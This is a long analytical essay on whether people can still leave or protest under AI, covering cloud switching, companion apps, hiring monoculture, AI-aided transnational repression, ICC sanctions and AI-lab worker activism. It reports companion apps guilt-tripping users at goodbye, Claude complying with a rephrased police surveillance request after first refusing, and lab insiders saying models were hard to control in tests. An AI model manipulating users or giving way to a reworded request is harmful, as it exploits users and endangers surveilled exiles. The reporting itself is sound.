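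The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets customers of cloud and similar online services switch providers with at most two months' notice. The old provider normally has 30 days to help complete the move, and from January 2027 it may not charge for this. These rules address the fees that the British authority complained about, and should help businesses that rent AI models through a cloud. They don't oblige a provider to give away its trade secrets, and it is less clear whether they cover the profile an assistant has built of its user.

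A right to data also does not give people a right to an equivalent service. When people switch carriers and keep their phone number, the new carrier can use it at once because all carriers' networks treat numbers the same way. AI developers have no common format for memories, permissions and half-finished tasks. Even if a law made the shopkeeper's old provider hand over every file, switching could still take her a week of work.

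### Apps that respond to a goodbye

People may become attached to AI products built for company rather than work. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells from users of six popular companion apps. In roughly two fifths of them, the app answered with an emotional appeal, such as making the user feel guilty for going so soon, hinting at something interesting the user was about to miss, or writing as though it were physically holding the user back. One of the six apps made no such appeals, so a companion app can evidently work without them.

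The researchers then tested these replies in experiments with about 3,300 American adults. Participants chatted with an AI companion, said goodbye, and received either a neutral or a manipulative reply. Manipulative replies kept people engaged after the goodbye for up to 14 times as long as neutral ones, on the measure that showed the largest effect. People stayed because they were curious or annoyed, not because they were enjoying themselves.

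This evidence is about leaving a conversation, a much smaller step than leaving a company. The same replies also made participants more likely to say they would stop using the app, especially when the reply sounded needy or controlling, so a company that prolongs conversations this way may later lose users. But a subtler appeal might not drive people away, since the hint about something interesting was the most effective reply and among the less resented.

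The experiment matters for other assistants because they can also try to persuade users to stay. An old-fashioned accounting program could make the cancel button hard to find, but an assistant the shopkeeper has used for two years could tell her, in the tone she likes, that now is a bad time to switch. De Freitas and colleagues did not test that, and a company selling a general-purpose assistant to users who want their accounts done has less to gain from making it seem hurt.

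### People judged by AI they did not choose

A rejected job applicant can apply elsewhere, but this helps only if other employers might decide differently. That is less likely under algorithmic monoculture, where employers use the same or similar models.

Suppose 100,000 people each apply to the same five employers, and every employer rejects 20% of them. If the five decide independently, the chance that all of them reject the same person is

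0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032.

If the five employers decide independently, all five reject 32 people. If they all use one model with the same settings, anyone rejected by one is rejected by all, and the number rises to 20,000. If three share a model and the other two decide independently, it is 800.

| How the five employers decide | Rejections in total | People rejected by all five |
|---|---|---|
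| Independently | 100,000 | 32 |
| Three share a model, two decide on their own | 100,000 | 800 |
| All five share a model | 100,000 | 20,000 |

No employer has become stricter, and an inspector who checked them one at a time would find the same 20% rejection rate at each. The harm is visible only to someone who tracks the same applicants across employers.

The first row is not a realistic picture of hiring before AI, because human recruiters also often reject the same people, sometimes for lacking a necessary qualification and sometimes out of a shared prejudice. So AI increases the number of people rejected by every employer only if models agree with one another more than recruiters did. If a single model replaced a prejudice all five employers shared, some people would gain an option they never had.

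Some applicants also benefit when employers share an algorithm. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2024), Peng and Garg show with a mathematical model that more applicants then get their first choice, because anyone the algorithm rates highly can get an offer from every employer. In the example, 80,000 people would have five offers each. The employers do worse, because they all make the same mistakes and no longer hire good people whom the others overlooked.

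In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups and colleagues compared competing commercial AI products on 11 sets of images, recordings and texts to measure how often all the products failed on the same items. This happened more often than it would have if the products' errors had been independent. When a product improved, it was mostly on items that another product already got right, so the items that every product got wrong tended to stay wrong. These products predate today's general-purpose models, so the study is now best read as historical evidence.

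*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) covered more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar mistakes, but the more accurate models also made similar mistakes when they came from different developers.

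This weakens an obvious remedy, having employers buy from different companies. It also means that better models can leave more people rejected by every employer. If 100,000 qualified people apply to five employers whose poor models each wrongly reject 10% of them, independently of one another, about one person is rejected by all five. If the employers instead use excellent models that wrongly reject only 2%, but always the same 2%, the total number of wrongful rejections falls from 50,000 to 10,000, while the number of people rejected by all five rises from one to 2,000. Real models fall somewhere between these extremes.

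Kim and colleagues also had models score CVs against job descriptions, then simulated a job market in which employers hired based on those scores. The results broadly matched the theory of monoculture. But real employers may add their own criteria, interview people or overrule the software.

Evidence from real employers is harder to get because it requires records of the same person's applications to many employers. In an American lawsuit, Derek Mobley says that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed his claim of age discrimination to proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. Workday denies that its software discriminates and says that employers make the decisions. That many rejections could result from monoculture, but they could also occur if each employer had a stronger candidate.

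If Mobley is right, he had no good way to respond by leaving. He was never Workday's customer, so he had no payment to withhold, and an employer that wrongly rejects someone rarely learns what it lost. He could look for employers that use other software, but applicants often can't tell which software an employer uses, and if Kim and colleagues' results carry over to hiring, a different product might well reject him too.

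## Case reports: states that reach people who have left

Leaving a country often used to give people refuge from its government, even if nothing changed at home. Evidence on whether it still does comes mostly from case reports, in which investigators describe particular incidents. These reports can show that a government reached someone abroad, and sometimes how, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens or how much difference AI made.

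### How often governments pursue people abroad

States target critics abroad through murder, kidnapping, deportation, spyware and threats to relatives, a practice known as transnational repression. The human rights organisation Freedom House keeps a database of physical incidents. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan (2026), in *Collaboration and Resistance*, count 126 new incidents in 2025 and 1,375 since 2014. At least 54 governments, more than a quarter of the world's total, have tried to silence critics abroad. Ten of them account for over 70% of the incidents and China alone for 319, according to CIVICUS's *Transnational repression* (2026).

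Most of these governments had help from the host country. The 2025 incidents included 49 detentions and 48 unlawful deportations, which usually require the host country's police or immigration officers. In February 2025 Thailand sent 40 Uyghur men back to China, although other countries had offered to take them. A Thai minister said this avoided "retaliation from China". Kenya's foreign minister admitted that Kenyan officers had helped Ugandan agents seize the opposition politician Kizza Besigye in Nairobi. More than half of the incidents took place in Southeast Asia and East Africa, while 14 took place in Europe, so an exile's safety depends heavily on where they can get a visa.

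Governments also misuse Interpol, which passes requests between the police forces of 196 countries. A *Red Notice* is a request to find and detain a wanted person. Interpol has 45 people to check more than 10,000 of these notices a year. Leaked documents showed that it approved 90% of Russia's requests even after introducing extra checks on them. When people complained about a notice against them, Interpol removed it in about half of cases.

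The database almost certainly misses many incidents. It covers only direct physical acts, so it leaves out online harassment, spyware and threats to relatives. It also leaves out people whose fate nobody could establish, such as dozens of asylum seekers whom the United States deported to Iran. *The Golden Age of Transnational Repression* (Schenkkan, 2025) gives the total up to 2024 as 1,219. Adding the 126 incidents from 2025 makes 1,345, which is 30 short of the new total, so Freedom House presumably learned of some older incidents later. It does not estimate how many it still misses. Nobody knows how many exiled critics there are either, so a journalist cannot work out his own risk from the count.

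The uncounted threats may well be more common. Schenkkan describes how officials use phones and messaging apps to threaten exiles through family members who stayed behind. Surveillance can also undermine an exile's attempts to use voice. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, spyware was probably active on Carine Kanimba's phone while she and Belgium's foreign minister discussed her father's release from prison in Rwanda.

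### What state-linked groups used AI for

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes in unusual detail how AI can do some of the work that the Stasi needed agents for. Between January and July 2026, Anthropic found a commercial surveillance company, and groups and individuals linked to the Chinese, Iranian and Malian governments, using its model Claude for surveillance. Their targets abroad included Hong Kong democracy campaigners, Uyghurs, Tibetans, Falun Gong followers and opponents of Iran's government.

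Some of them used Claude to translate. A person aligned with the Chinese government, who knew no Arabic, used it to write to people in Syria in their own dialect and try to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters. Others used it to sort public information. An Iranian unit had it analyse more than 155,000 tweets, which gave the unit 39 opposition and emigrant accounts to watch.

Much of the work was routine reporting. A local Chinese security bureau used Claude for daily briefings on dissidents and human rights groups abroad, and asked it about the route of a march in Vancouver. Anthropic also describes a Chinese intelligence unit that covers religious affairs. The unit once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month.

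Jacob Klein, who leads this work at Anthropic, said AI was making state surveillance cheaper but not changing whom governments target, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Lower costs could still let a government watch more people in the same communities. Suppose a government spends $1 million a year watching exiles, and analysts and translators cost $10,000 per exile. It can watch 100 people, probably the best known. If AI cut the cost to $500 per exile, the same budget would cover 2,000, including people who were previously too minor to justify the expense, such as a journalist with a small newsletter. The government would also need fewer employees, any of whom might refuse the work or leak it. Anthropic published no costs, so the real saving is unknown.

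Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen of Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital threats to activists, analysed these cases in October 2026 in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*. They welcomed the concrete detail, since earlier warnings about AI and transnational repression had mostly extrapolated from what the technology could do. According to the news site anoni.net, in *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), they were struck by how a handful of staff could now oversee partly automated surveillance. They warned that its results could help a government follow people, coerce them or recruit informants among them. In their earlier interviews, people who had faced digital threats described fear and isolation. Some had censored themselves or given up campaigning, so a government can weaken exiles'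 voice without using physical force.

All the cases that Pundyk and colleagues discuss come from Anthropic, which could see only activity on its own service and chose to publish notable cases rather than typical ones. In February 2026, OpenAI also reported a Chinese operation against dissidents, according to The Online Citizen's *OpenAI reveals Chinese influence operation targeting dissidents through ChatGPT data* (2026). Disclosures from two companies make it less likely that Anthropic's cases are a fluke, but they can't show how common such operations are.

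It is also uncertain who was behind some of the cases and what came of them. Anthropic had high confidence that the Iranian units belonged to the country's security apparatus, but only low confidence that the recruiter in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security. The recruiter also planned a campaign against exiled Uyghur journalists, but Anthropic does not report that it took place. The surveillance company had prepared more than 255 fake social media accounts, though Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used them against real targets. None of the cases shows that a physical attack followed.

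Claude refused some of the requests, but not reliably. In one case it refused to write a report for Chinese police, but when the user rephrased the request, it complied and named ten private citizens for the police to control. Banning an account doesn't always stop an operation. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on a locally installed model, so closing the consultant's account did not switch it off. Sabin (2026) reports in *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that some banned users move to open models. Open-weight models make it easier for a security agency to leave an AI company, as they do for the shopkeeper.

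An exile may never have used Claude, and probably won't find out if a government is using it to watch him. Pundyk and colleagues therefore want AI companies to warn affected communities in their own languages. Google and Apple already warn people about state-backed attacks, but only their own users.

### How the United States reached a judge in Europe

Some governments can also reach people through companies that are hard to avoid. The clearest recent case involves the United States and the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries people for war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. In this case, an institution reached people who never belonged to it. This is not transnational repression as Freedom House defines it, because the people affected need not have any national connection to the United States. AI did not cause the case.

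On 20 August 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court. He had authorised arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. The sanctions, based on Executive Order 14203, which President Trump had signed that February, bar Guillou from the United States and freeze any assets he has there. They also forbid Americans and American companies to provide services to him or receive them from him. Guillou called this ban "the heart of the sanctions", according to Agence Europe's *Sanctioned by US, ICC judge Nicolas Guillou warns of Europe’s banking*.

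Guillou lives in Europe, but much of his daily life had depended on American companies. According to heise online's *How a French judge was digitally cut off by the USA*, Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal closed his accounts. Expedia cancelled his booking at a hotel in France within hours. He could no longer use most credit cards, because Visa and Mastercard dominate the market. Corlin adds in *US sanctions turn International Criminal Court judge’s daily life into a nightmare* that an online order could fail if an American delivery company was involved.

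Some banks outside the United States went further than they had to, closing the accounts of people under sanctions or refusing transfers to and from them. Guillou and others call this *over-compliance*. Nearly all banks that operate internationally have close ties to the American financial system, as The Express Tribune's *US sanctions ICC president, senior lawyer* notes, and do not want to risk them.

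Suppose a European bank earns €200 a year from a judge's account and estimates a 1 in 100,000 chance that keeping it would cost €1 billion in American business. The expected loss is €10,000, so the bank closes the account, even though keeping it would almost certainly have cost it nothing. The judge can't influence the bank by threatening to leave, because the bank depends on the United States far more than on him.

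On 18 August 2026 the United States extended the sanctions to the Court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer, Abdoulaye Seye. *US Sanctions Against ICC President Tomoko Akane* (2026), by the campaign group No Peace Without Justice, lists a total of 13 current or former Court officials under sanctions, along with a United Nations expert, Francesca Albanese, and three Palestinian human rights groups. The US government, which has never joined the Court, says that the Court threatens American personnel.

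On 9 October the United States sanctioned the Court itself and gave others six months to wind down their dealings with it. By December, according to Amnesty International's *EU* (2026), the Court risked losing basic banking, which would make it hard to pay its staff or receive money from its member states. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) warns that fear of sanctions could also stop other organisations from giving the Court evidence or representing victims.

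People under these sanctions can still use voice by suing in American courts, but so far this has not won them lasting relief. In May 2026 a federal court ordered the government to take Albanese off the list. An appeals court suspended the order nine days later, and the government put her back on, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Three International Criminal Court judges sued in June, and their case was still pending when the United States sanctioned the Court itself, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

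Guillou, who is 50, said he could cope because he remembered life in the 1990s. He thought the same sanctions would be "a true civil death" for a 25-year-old who did everything online. AI could make sanctions even harder to live under if people come to handle their money, work and correspondence through assistants. The ban on American services presumably covers assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A person under sanctions could run an open model at home, but their blocked cards would still not work.

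### Surveillance and protest at home

Surveillance can also make it harder to stay and protest, which people might do instead if leaving gives them less refuge. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman studied facial recognition in China, using nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and records of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest. They found that local governments bought more facial recognition technology, and more cameras to use with it, in the months after unrest in their area.

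It is harder to tell whether these purchases reduced later protest, because the places that bought the most had often had the most unrest to begin with. The researchers therefore looked at how protest changed with the weather. More people protest when the weather is good, but they found that good weather increased protest less in places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition. As an invented example, a month of good weather might raise the number of protests from 10 to 15 in a city with little facial recognition, but only from 10 to 12 in a city with a lot of it.

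The contracts also helped the companies that won them. These companies produced about 49% more software in the two years after a contract than before it, and became more likely to export. A city that buys cameras to control its own protesters may therefore help develop products that other governments can buy.

The weather comparison is indirect, and cities that bought facial recognition may also have tightened policing in other ways. Protests may have gone unreported more often in closely watched cities, which would exaggerate the effect. The study tested only facial recognition, an older and narrower technology than today's general-purpose models, which a government could also use to read messages and write reports.

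Surveillance of this kind makes it harder to complain. In the game with the hospital, a nurse who found it harder to complain left instead. A citizen cannot leave so easily if the government can pick him out of a crowd at home and threaten his parents once he is abroad. He may therefore stay and keep quiet.

Exit and voice also weaken together because exiles often speak for people who can't speak safely at home. Chinese police used Claude to monitor the account "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher", which collects protest footage and censored news from inside China. If the police silenced accounts like this one, protesters would find it harder to tell one another and the rest of the world what was happening.

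### What still protects exiles

Many exiles go on organising despite the pressure. In August 2026 China's ambassador contacted the Argentine government about a human rights conference in Buenos Aires where the exiled Uyghur activist Dolkun Isa was due to speak. The city cancelled the venue, but the conference went ahead elsewhere. In April that year Zambia, which owes China billions of dollars, had called off RightsCon, a global conference on digital rights, apparently because Taiwanese activists were taking part.

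Technology helps both exiles and the governments that pursue them. Schenkkan argues that emigrants matter more in politics than they used to, partly because what they say abroad now reaches people at home easily. This also gives their governments more reason to silence them. AI translation could help exiles publish in several languages and help officials read what they publish.

A host country can also protect people. In October 2025 French police moved a Russian campaigner for prisoners' rights between safe houses until they arrested the suspects in a possible plot to kill him. Spain granted asylum to two Salvadoran lawyers whose government had pursued them through Interpol. But very few people get police protection, and Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan note that everyone else has to pay for their own security. Britain has trained its police to deal with transnational repression, but in December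 2025 a man there assaulted an exiled former adviser to Pakistan's Imran Khan outside the adviser's home.

Different parts of the same government can work against each other. American prosecutors won a conviction over a plot to murder an Iranian activist, while immigration officers deported an exiled Russian dissident whom Russia promptly arrested. According to Citizen Lab's *How to Combat Transnational Repression* (2026), exiles who survive an attack rarely get justice because foreign officials often have immunity, courts have little power over acts abroad, and governments don't want to damage relations with one another.

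Still, the attacks depend heavily on the host country. AI may help a government find the journalist, but the government usually needs somebody to arrest him to get him back, and a host country can refuse. The host country has much less control over messages to his parents.

### When countries try to leave

The sanctions on the Court have strengthened calls in Europe for *digital sovereignty*, a country's ability to run essential services such as payments, cloud computing and AI without depending on foreign companies. Moving to such services would in effect be exit by states, because Europe is a customer of American firms and could protect people like Guillou by switching to suppliers that the United States cannot command.

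For some services there is nothing to switch to. International card networks handled two thirds of card payments in the euro area in the first half of 2024. In February 2026 the European Central Bank recommended introducing a digital euro, a public form of electronic money, partly to reduce dependence on these networks. A new payment system is also hard to switch to, because customers have little use for it until most shops accept it, and shops have little use for it until customers have it. Guillou thinks only Europe as a whole is big enough to build one.

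A quicker option is the EU's Blocking Statute, a 1996 regulation that forbids European companies from obeying certain foreign sanctions and makes them liable for damages if they do. The EU could extend it to the sanctions on the Court. In the example of the judge's account, this would help if the bank expected to lose more than €10,000 by closing the account. The bank would have a reason to resist American pressure, though the judge would still lack a working card.

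In *The Clock Is Ticking*, Reboul (2026) urged the EU to use the statute before the six months run out. In November the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, called the statute a last resort, according to EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026), and the European Commission would not say whether or when it would act. Amnesty International proposes that the European Central Bank open an account for the Court, which the bank's own statute allows. Publicly owned banks with little American business could then serve the Court's staff.

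Europe's plans have not yet restrained the United States, which imposed sanctions on the Court itself eight months after the central bank's recommendation. A credible threat to stop buying American services might do more, since American companies would lose a large market and could press their government to relent. But the threat is weak while Europe has so few replacements for those services ready.

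A European payment system would also give European authorities more power over the people who rely on it. It would have protected Guillou from the United States, but it might not protect a critic of a European government that could order his account closed. The critic would be safer with access to both systems, because no single government could then cut him off.

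## Workplace evidence: does the threat to quit still count?

In the game with the hospital, a nurse's threat to quit worked only if she had somewhere else to go and the hospital needed her. Much of that need comes from the cost of replacing her. Suppose she asks for a fairer rota that would cost the hospital $6,000 over the next year. Hiring a new nurse, paying for agency cover and waiting while the newcomer learns the ward would cost $10,000, so the hospital changes the rota. If an AI system that coaches new nurses cut the cost of replacing her to $4,000, the hospital would let her leave, even if she had as many job offers as before. AI could also eliminate those offers if other hospitals automated and stopped hiring.

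But AI could help her too. It might find her jobs she would never have heard of or help her retrain. And if she is the only person on the ward who knows when to overrule the software, she becomes more expensive to replace.

### Fewer openings

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US, co-founded by former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million (about 4.5%) fewer white-collar jobs than growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to people "not being hired in the first place" rather than to layoffs.

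Slow hiring also weakens people who already have jobs, because it leaves them fewer jobs to move to. Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on the economy, writes that tighter job markets, by contrast, "give workers options".

The researchers warn that AI may not explain the whole gap. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, and many firms had hired too many people during the pandemic. The April 2023 starting point also matters because it came at the end of that hiring boom and only five months after ChatGPT's release.

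Comparing industries gives a better clue. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed across the whole economy. That drop is small. If 20% of postings were normally entry-level, the share would have fallen to between 18.4% and 19.4%. AI may also not be the cause, because higher interest rates may have hurt industries that use a lot of AI, such as software, the most.

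Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen dealt with part of this problem in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) by using American payroll records to compare workers within the same firms. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by roughly 13% relative to less exposed ones. Higher interest rates would not easily explain why a firm cut back on young programmers more than on its other young staff. Older workers in the exposed occupations kept their jobs, and pay changed little.

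*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) links surveys of 25,000 workers in Denmark to official records of their pay and hours. It finds that AI chatbots had almost no effect on either, and rules out average changes of more than a percent or two. The data end in 2024, before AI agents could finish long tasks on their own, so the study is better evidence about chatbots than about the systems firms use now.

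### What happens to bargaining power

A worker can lose bargaining power while keeping her job and her pay. Employers seldom cut wages, so the loss might appear first as a smaller pay rise next year or a worse rota. Evidence on how employers respond to outside offers, or on what it costs them to replace people who leave, would be more revealing, but researchers have published far more about AI and employment than about either of these.

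Quit rates don't show whether AI has weakened the threat to quit. About 3% of American workers quit each month at the peak in 2021 and 2022, compared with about 2% by the end of 2024. Most of that decline came as the job market cooled after the pandemic, before AI could do much office work unaided. A low quit rate can also mean either that workers are content or that they are stuck.

One workplace study bears on the cost of replacing workers. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies based on past conversations, including what the best agents did. Agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average, with newcomers gaining much more and the most experienced agents gaining little. Agents with the assistant did as well after two months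 on the job as agents without it did after more than six.

The newcomers benefited in at least one way, by becoming good at the job sooner. But the same result could weaken the experienced agents' bargaining position, because an employer that can train a replacement in two months instead of six loses less when one of them quits. The replacement's skill also comes partly from the veterans' own know-how. This is an inference, because the study measured productivity and not what happened when agents asked for more money. It also used a much weaker model than companies have now.

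AI could raise workers' bargaining power by correcting their beliefs about what they could earn elsewhere. In *Worker Beliefs about Outside Options* (2024), Jäger, Roth, Roussille and Schoefer found that Germans in low-paying firms underestimated this because they assumed that other employers paid about what their own did. An assistant that told them the going rate could show them that they already had a credible threat to quit. The Burning Glass Institute also argues that AI is opening new routes between jobs, but only for people able to reach them.

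### Unions as an alternative to quitting

In *What Do Unions Do?* (1984), Richard Freeman and James Medoff applied Hirschman's framework to the workplace. They argued that a worker who dislikes her conditions can do little except leave unless she has a union, which lets her bargain and file grievances. They found that American union members were less likely to quit than non-members on the same pay, and stayed in their jobs longer.

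Surveys of the period also tended to find union members less satisfied with their jobs, even though they quit less often. Freeman and Medoff thought that unions encouraged people to speak up about problems they would otherwise have tolerated or quit over. But people who expect to stay in a job also have more reason to want a union, which could partly explain why union members quit less. An experiment that gave Indian garment workers a chance to complain is stronger evidence that voice itself keeps people from leaving.

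Unions can't fully replace the threat to quit, because a strike, like quitting, hurts an employer only if the employer needs the labour. Legal rights should weaken less as employers need less labour. If a contract requires an independent arbitrator to review every dismissal, the employer has to comply even if it could easily do without the worker.

### Workers on the board

Some countries give workers seats on company boards, which should let them influence decisions without threatening to leave or strike. In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) used a change in German law to test the effects of these seats. Until August 1994, even small stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. The reform abolished this rule for new corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for existing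 ones. The researchers compared firms founded shortly before the change with firms founded shortly after, and checked the results against another type of company whose rules had stayed the same.

Having workers on the board barely raised wages, and workers didn't get a larger share of the firm's earnings. But the firms built up tens of percent more capital, such as buildings and machines, and outsourced less of their work. Economists had often predicted that owners would invest less if workers had the power to claim the proceeds.

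Worker directors' minority position on boards explains much of the result on wages. On a board of nine with three worker directors, the six shareholder representatives win any vote in which they agree. The workers can decide the outcome only when those six split, for example if two join the workers to outvote the other four. In Germany's largest companies, workers hold half the seats, but the chair usually comes from the shareholders' side and can break a tie. German firms also set much of their pay through agreements with unions, outside the boardroom.

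Worker directors still see the company's plans early and can argue about them. That may be how they affected investment and outsourcing, where owners had something to gain from listening. Harju, Jäger and Schoefer reached a similar conclusion about Finland in *Voice at Work* (2021). A 1991 law there gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation in company decision-making. Workers were no less likely to quit afterwards, contrary to what Freeman and Medoff's account of unions would suggest. Their pay and conditions improved slightly at most. Interviews suggested that the representatives mainly helped the two sides share information.

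So a seat without enough votes is closer to affective voice than to effective voice, even though the vote is formally binding.

### How OpenAI's staff overruled its board

People who build advanced AI have been in a much stronger position than most workers, because few others can do their jobs and several rich companies want to hire them. They showed this after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It was the board of the non-profit that controlled the company, and its duty was to put the mission of benefiting humanity ahead of investors' profits.

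Within three days of Altman's dismissal, more than 700 of OpenAI's about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. Microsoft had already offered Altman a job and was ready to hire the staff too. Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. One of them, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had also signed the letter.

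Both parts of the threat were unusually strong. The staff could move together to an employer with the money and computers to continue their work, so they could keep their colleagues and projects. OpenAI would have been worth very little without them. We can't tell how much the letter achieved by itself, because Microsoft and other investors were also pressing for Altman's return. Employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion.

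OpenAI's board had a binding vote and a majority, which worker directors in Germany lack, but it still lost. It could dismiss a chief executive but could not run the company without people willing to work there. The threat to quit therefore prevailed over formal oversight. The people outside OpenAI whom the board was supposed to represent had no say, and the staff used their threat to bring back an executive rather than to make the company answer to anyone else.

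### What staff letters achieved in 2026

Google's employees had won an earlier dispute. In 2018 thousands of them signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse images from military drones, and several resigned. Google did not renew the contract. Amazon and Microsoft took over the work, as Nolan reported in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026), so the protest changed Google's conduct without stopping the military from getting the technology.

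In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses of its models. Anthropic insisted on banning their use for mass surveillance of Americans and for autonomous weapons. Staff at Google and OpenAI wrote an open letter urging their own companies to refuse the same uses. More than 160 people from Google and 40 from OpenAI signed in the first days, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The early Google signatories were under 1% of the nearly 200,000 employees at its parent company. OpenAI had fewer than 10,000 employees, and if it had close to that many, its early signatories were also under 1%. The letter later had almost 900 signatures.

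OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon within hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, on terms that seemed to include what Anthropic had rejected. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal. Losing one senior employee is minor compared with losing the 700 who threatened to quit OpenAI in 2023.

Google's staff tried again in April. In a letter signed by more than 600 people, they asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work and warned that AI systems "can centralize power" (Bloomberg, *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work*, 2026). Within days, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose".

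*UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that current and former employees blamed their loss of leverage since 2018 on cost-cutting, layoffs and spending on AI. Their accounts address bargaining power directly, which employment figures can't do, but they come from people who had just lost. Google also had more to lose by giving way than it did in 2018. The Pentagon had told its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products after Anthropic refused, and most of Google's competitors had accepted similar deals. The employees might therefore have failed even if they were as hard to replace as ever.

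In July, 4,500 Google workers petitioned for protection from layoffs (ABC7 San Francisco, *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections*, 2026), several times as many as signed the April letter. People who fear for their jobs are in a weak position to threaten to quit.

The largest letter across the AI companies that year, *Pacing the Frontier*, was addressed to the US government rather than to employers. More than 1,200 staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta asked the government in July to support international work on ways to slow AI development if it became necessary. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive signed the letter and that both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman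 said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

A letter that the bosses sign can't show whether staff can restrain them. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the companies "could just stop". Outside experts reply, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less careful rivals. If so, staff who pressed their own employer to slow down would mostly help its competitors, and the staff who signed were right to take their demand to a government.

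### A union at Google DeepMind

Some staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, concluded that letters were not enough. In May 2026, 98% of the Communication Workers Union members there who voted backed a bid for union recognition. They want Google to restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds.

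After voluntary talks failed, the Communication Workers Union and another union, Unite, applied on 12 November to a government committee that can order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google says it has acted in good faith and respects employees' right to choose. By December the organisers expected a vote soon among about 1,200 people.

If the union won the ballot, British law would oblige Google to negotiate with it, but mainly over pay, hours and holidays. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that DeepMind has argued that these limits exclude the choice of contracts and technologies. The union could therefore win and still have no legal right to bargain over the military work that led many people to support it. To influence that work, it would have to rely on how much DeepMind needs the union's members.

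The laboratory seems to need its researchers a great deal. Steinhorn's sources say that the researchers are scarce, that the laboratory worries about losing them, and that it has had no layoffs for years. These sources support the union, so they may overrate its chances, but the same facts would explain why managers have been cautious.

DeepMind's contracts forbid these researchers from ever criticising the company, even after they leave. One researcher told the *Washington Post* that even an unenforceable clause would "basically intimidate people" (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*). AI company staff had complained about such agreements before. In a 2024 letter quoted by The Hill, 13 current and former employees of three companies described themselves as "among the few people who can hold [the companies] accountable".

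Sofia Liguori, a researcher who resigned over military contracts, published the clause when she left. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is now looking to amend it for existing contracts. If she had resigned silently, DeepMind would have learned only that it had lost a physicist. Her public resignation also gave the colleagues who stayed an issue to organise around.

### When AI does the research

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (November 2026) reported that many people at the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared executives would put profit first. OpenAI pointed to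 new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

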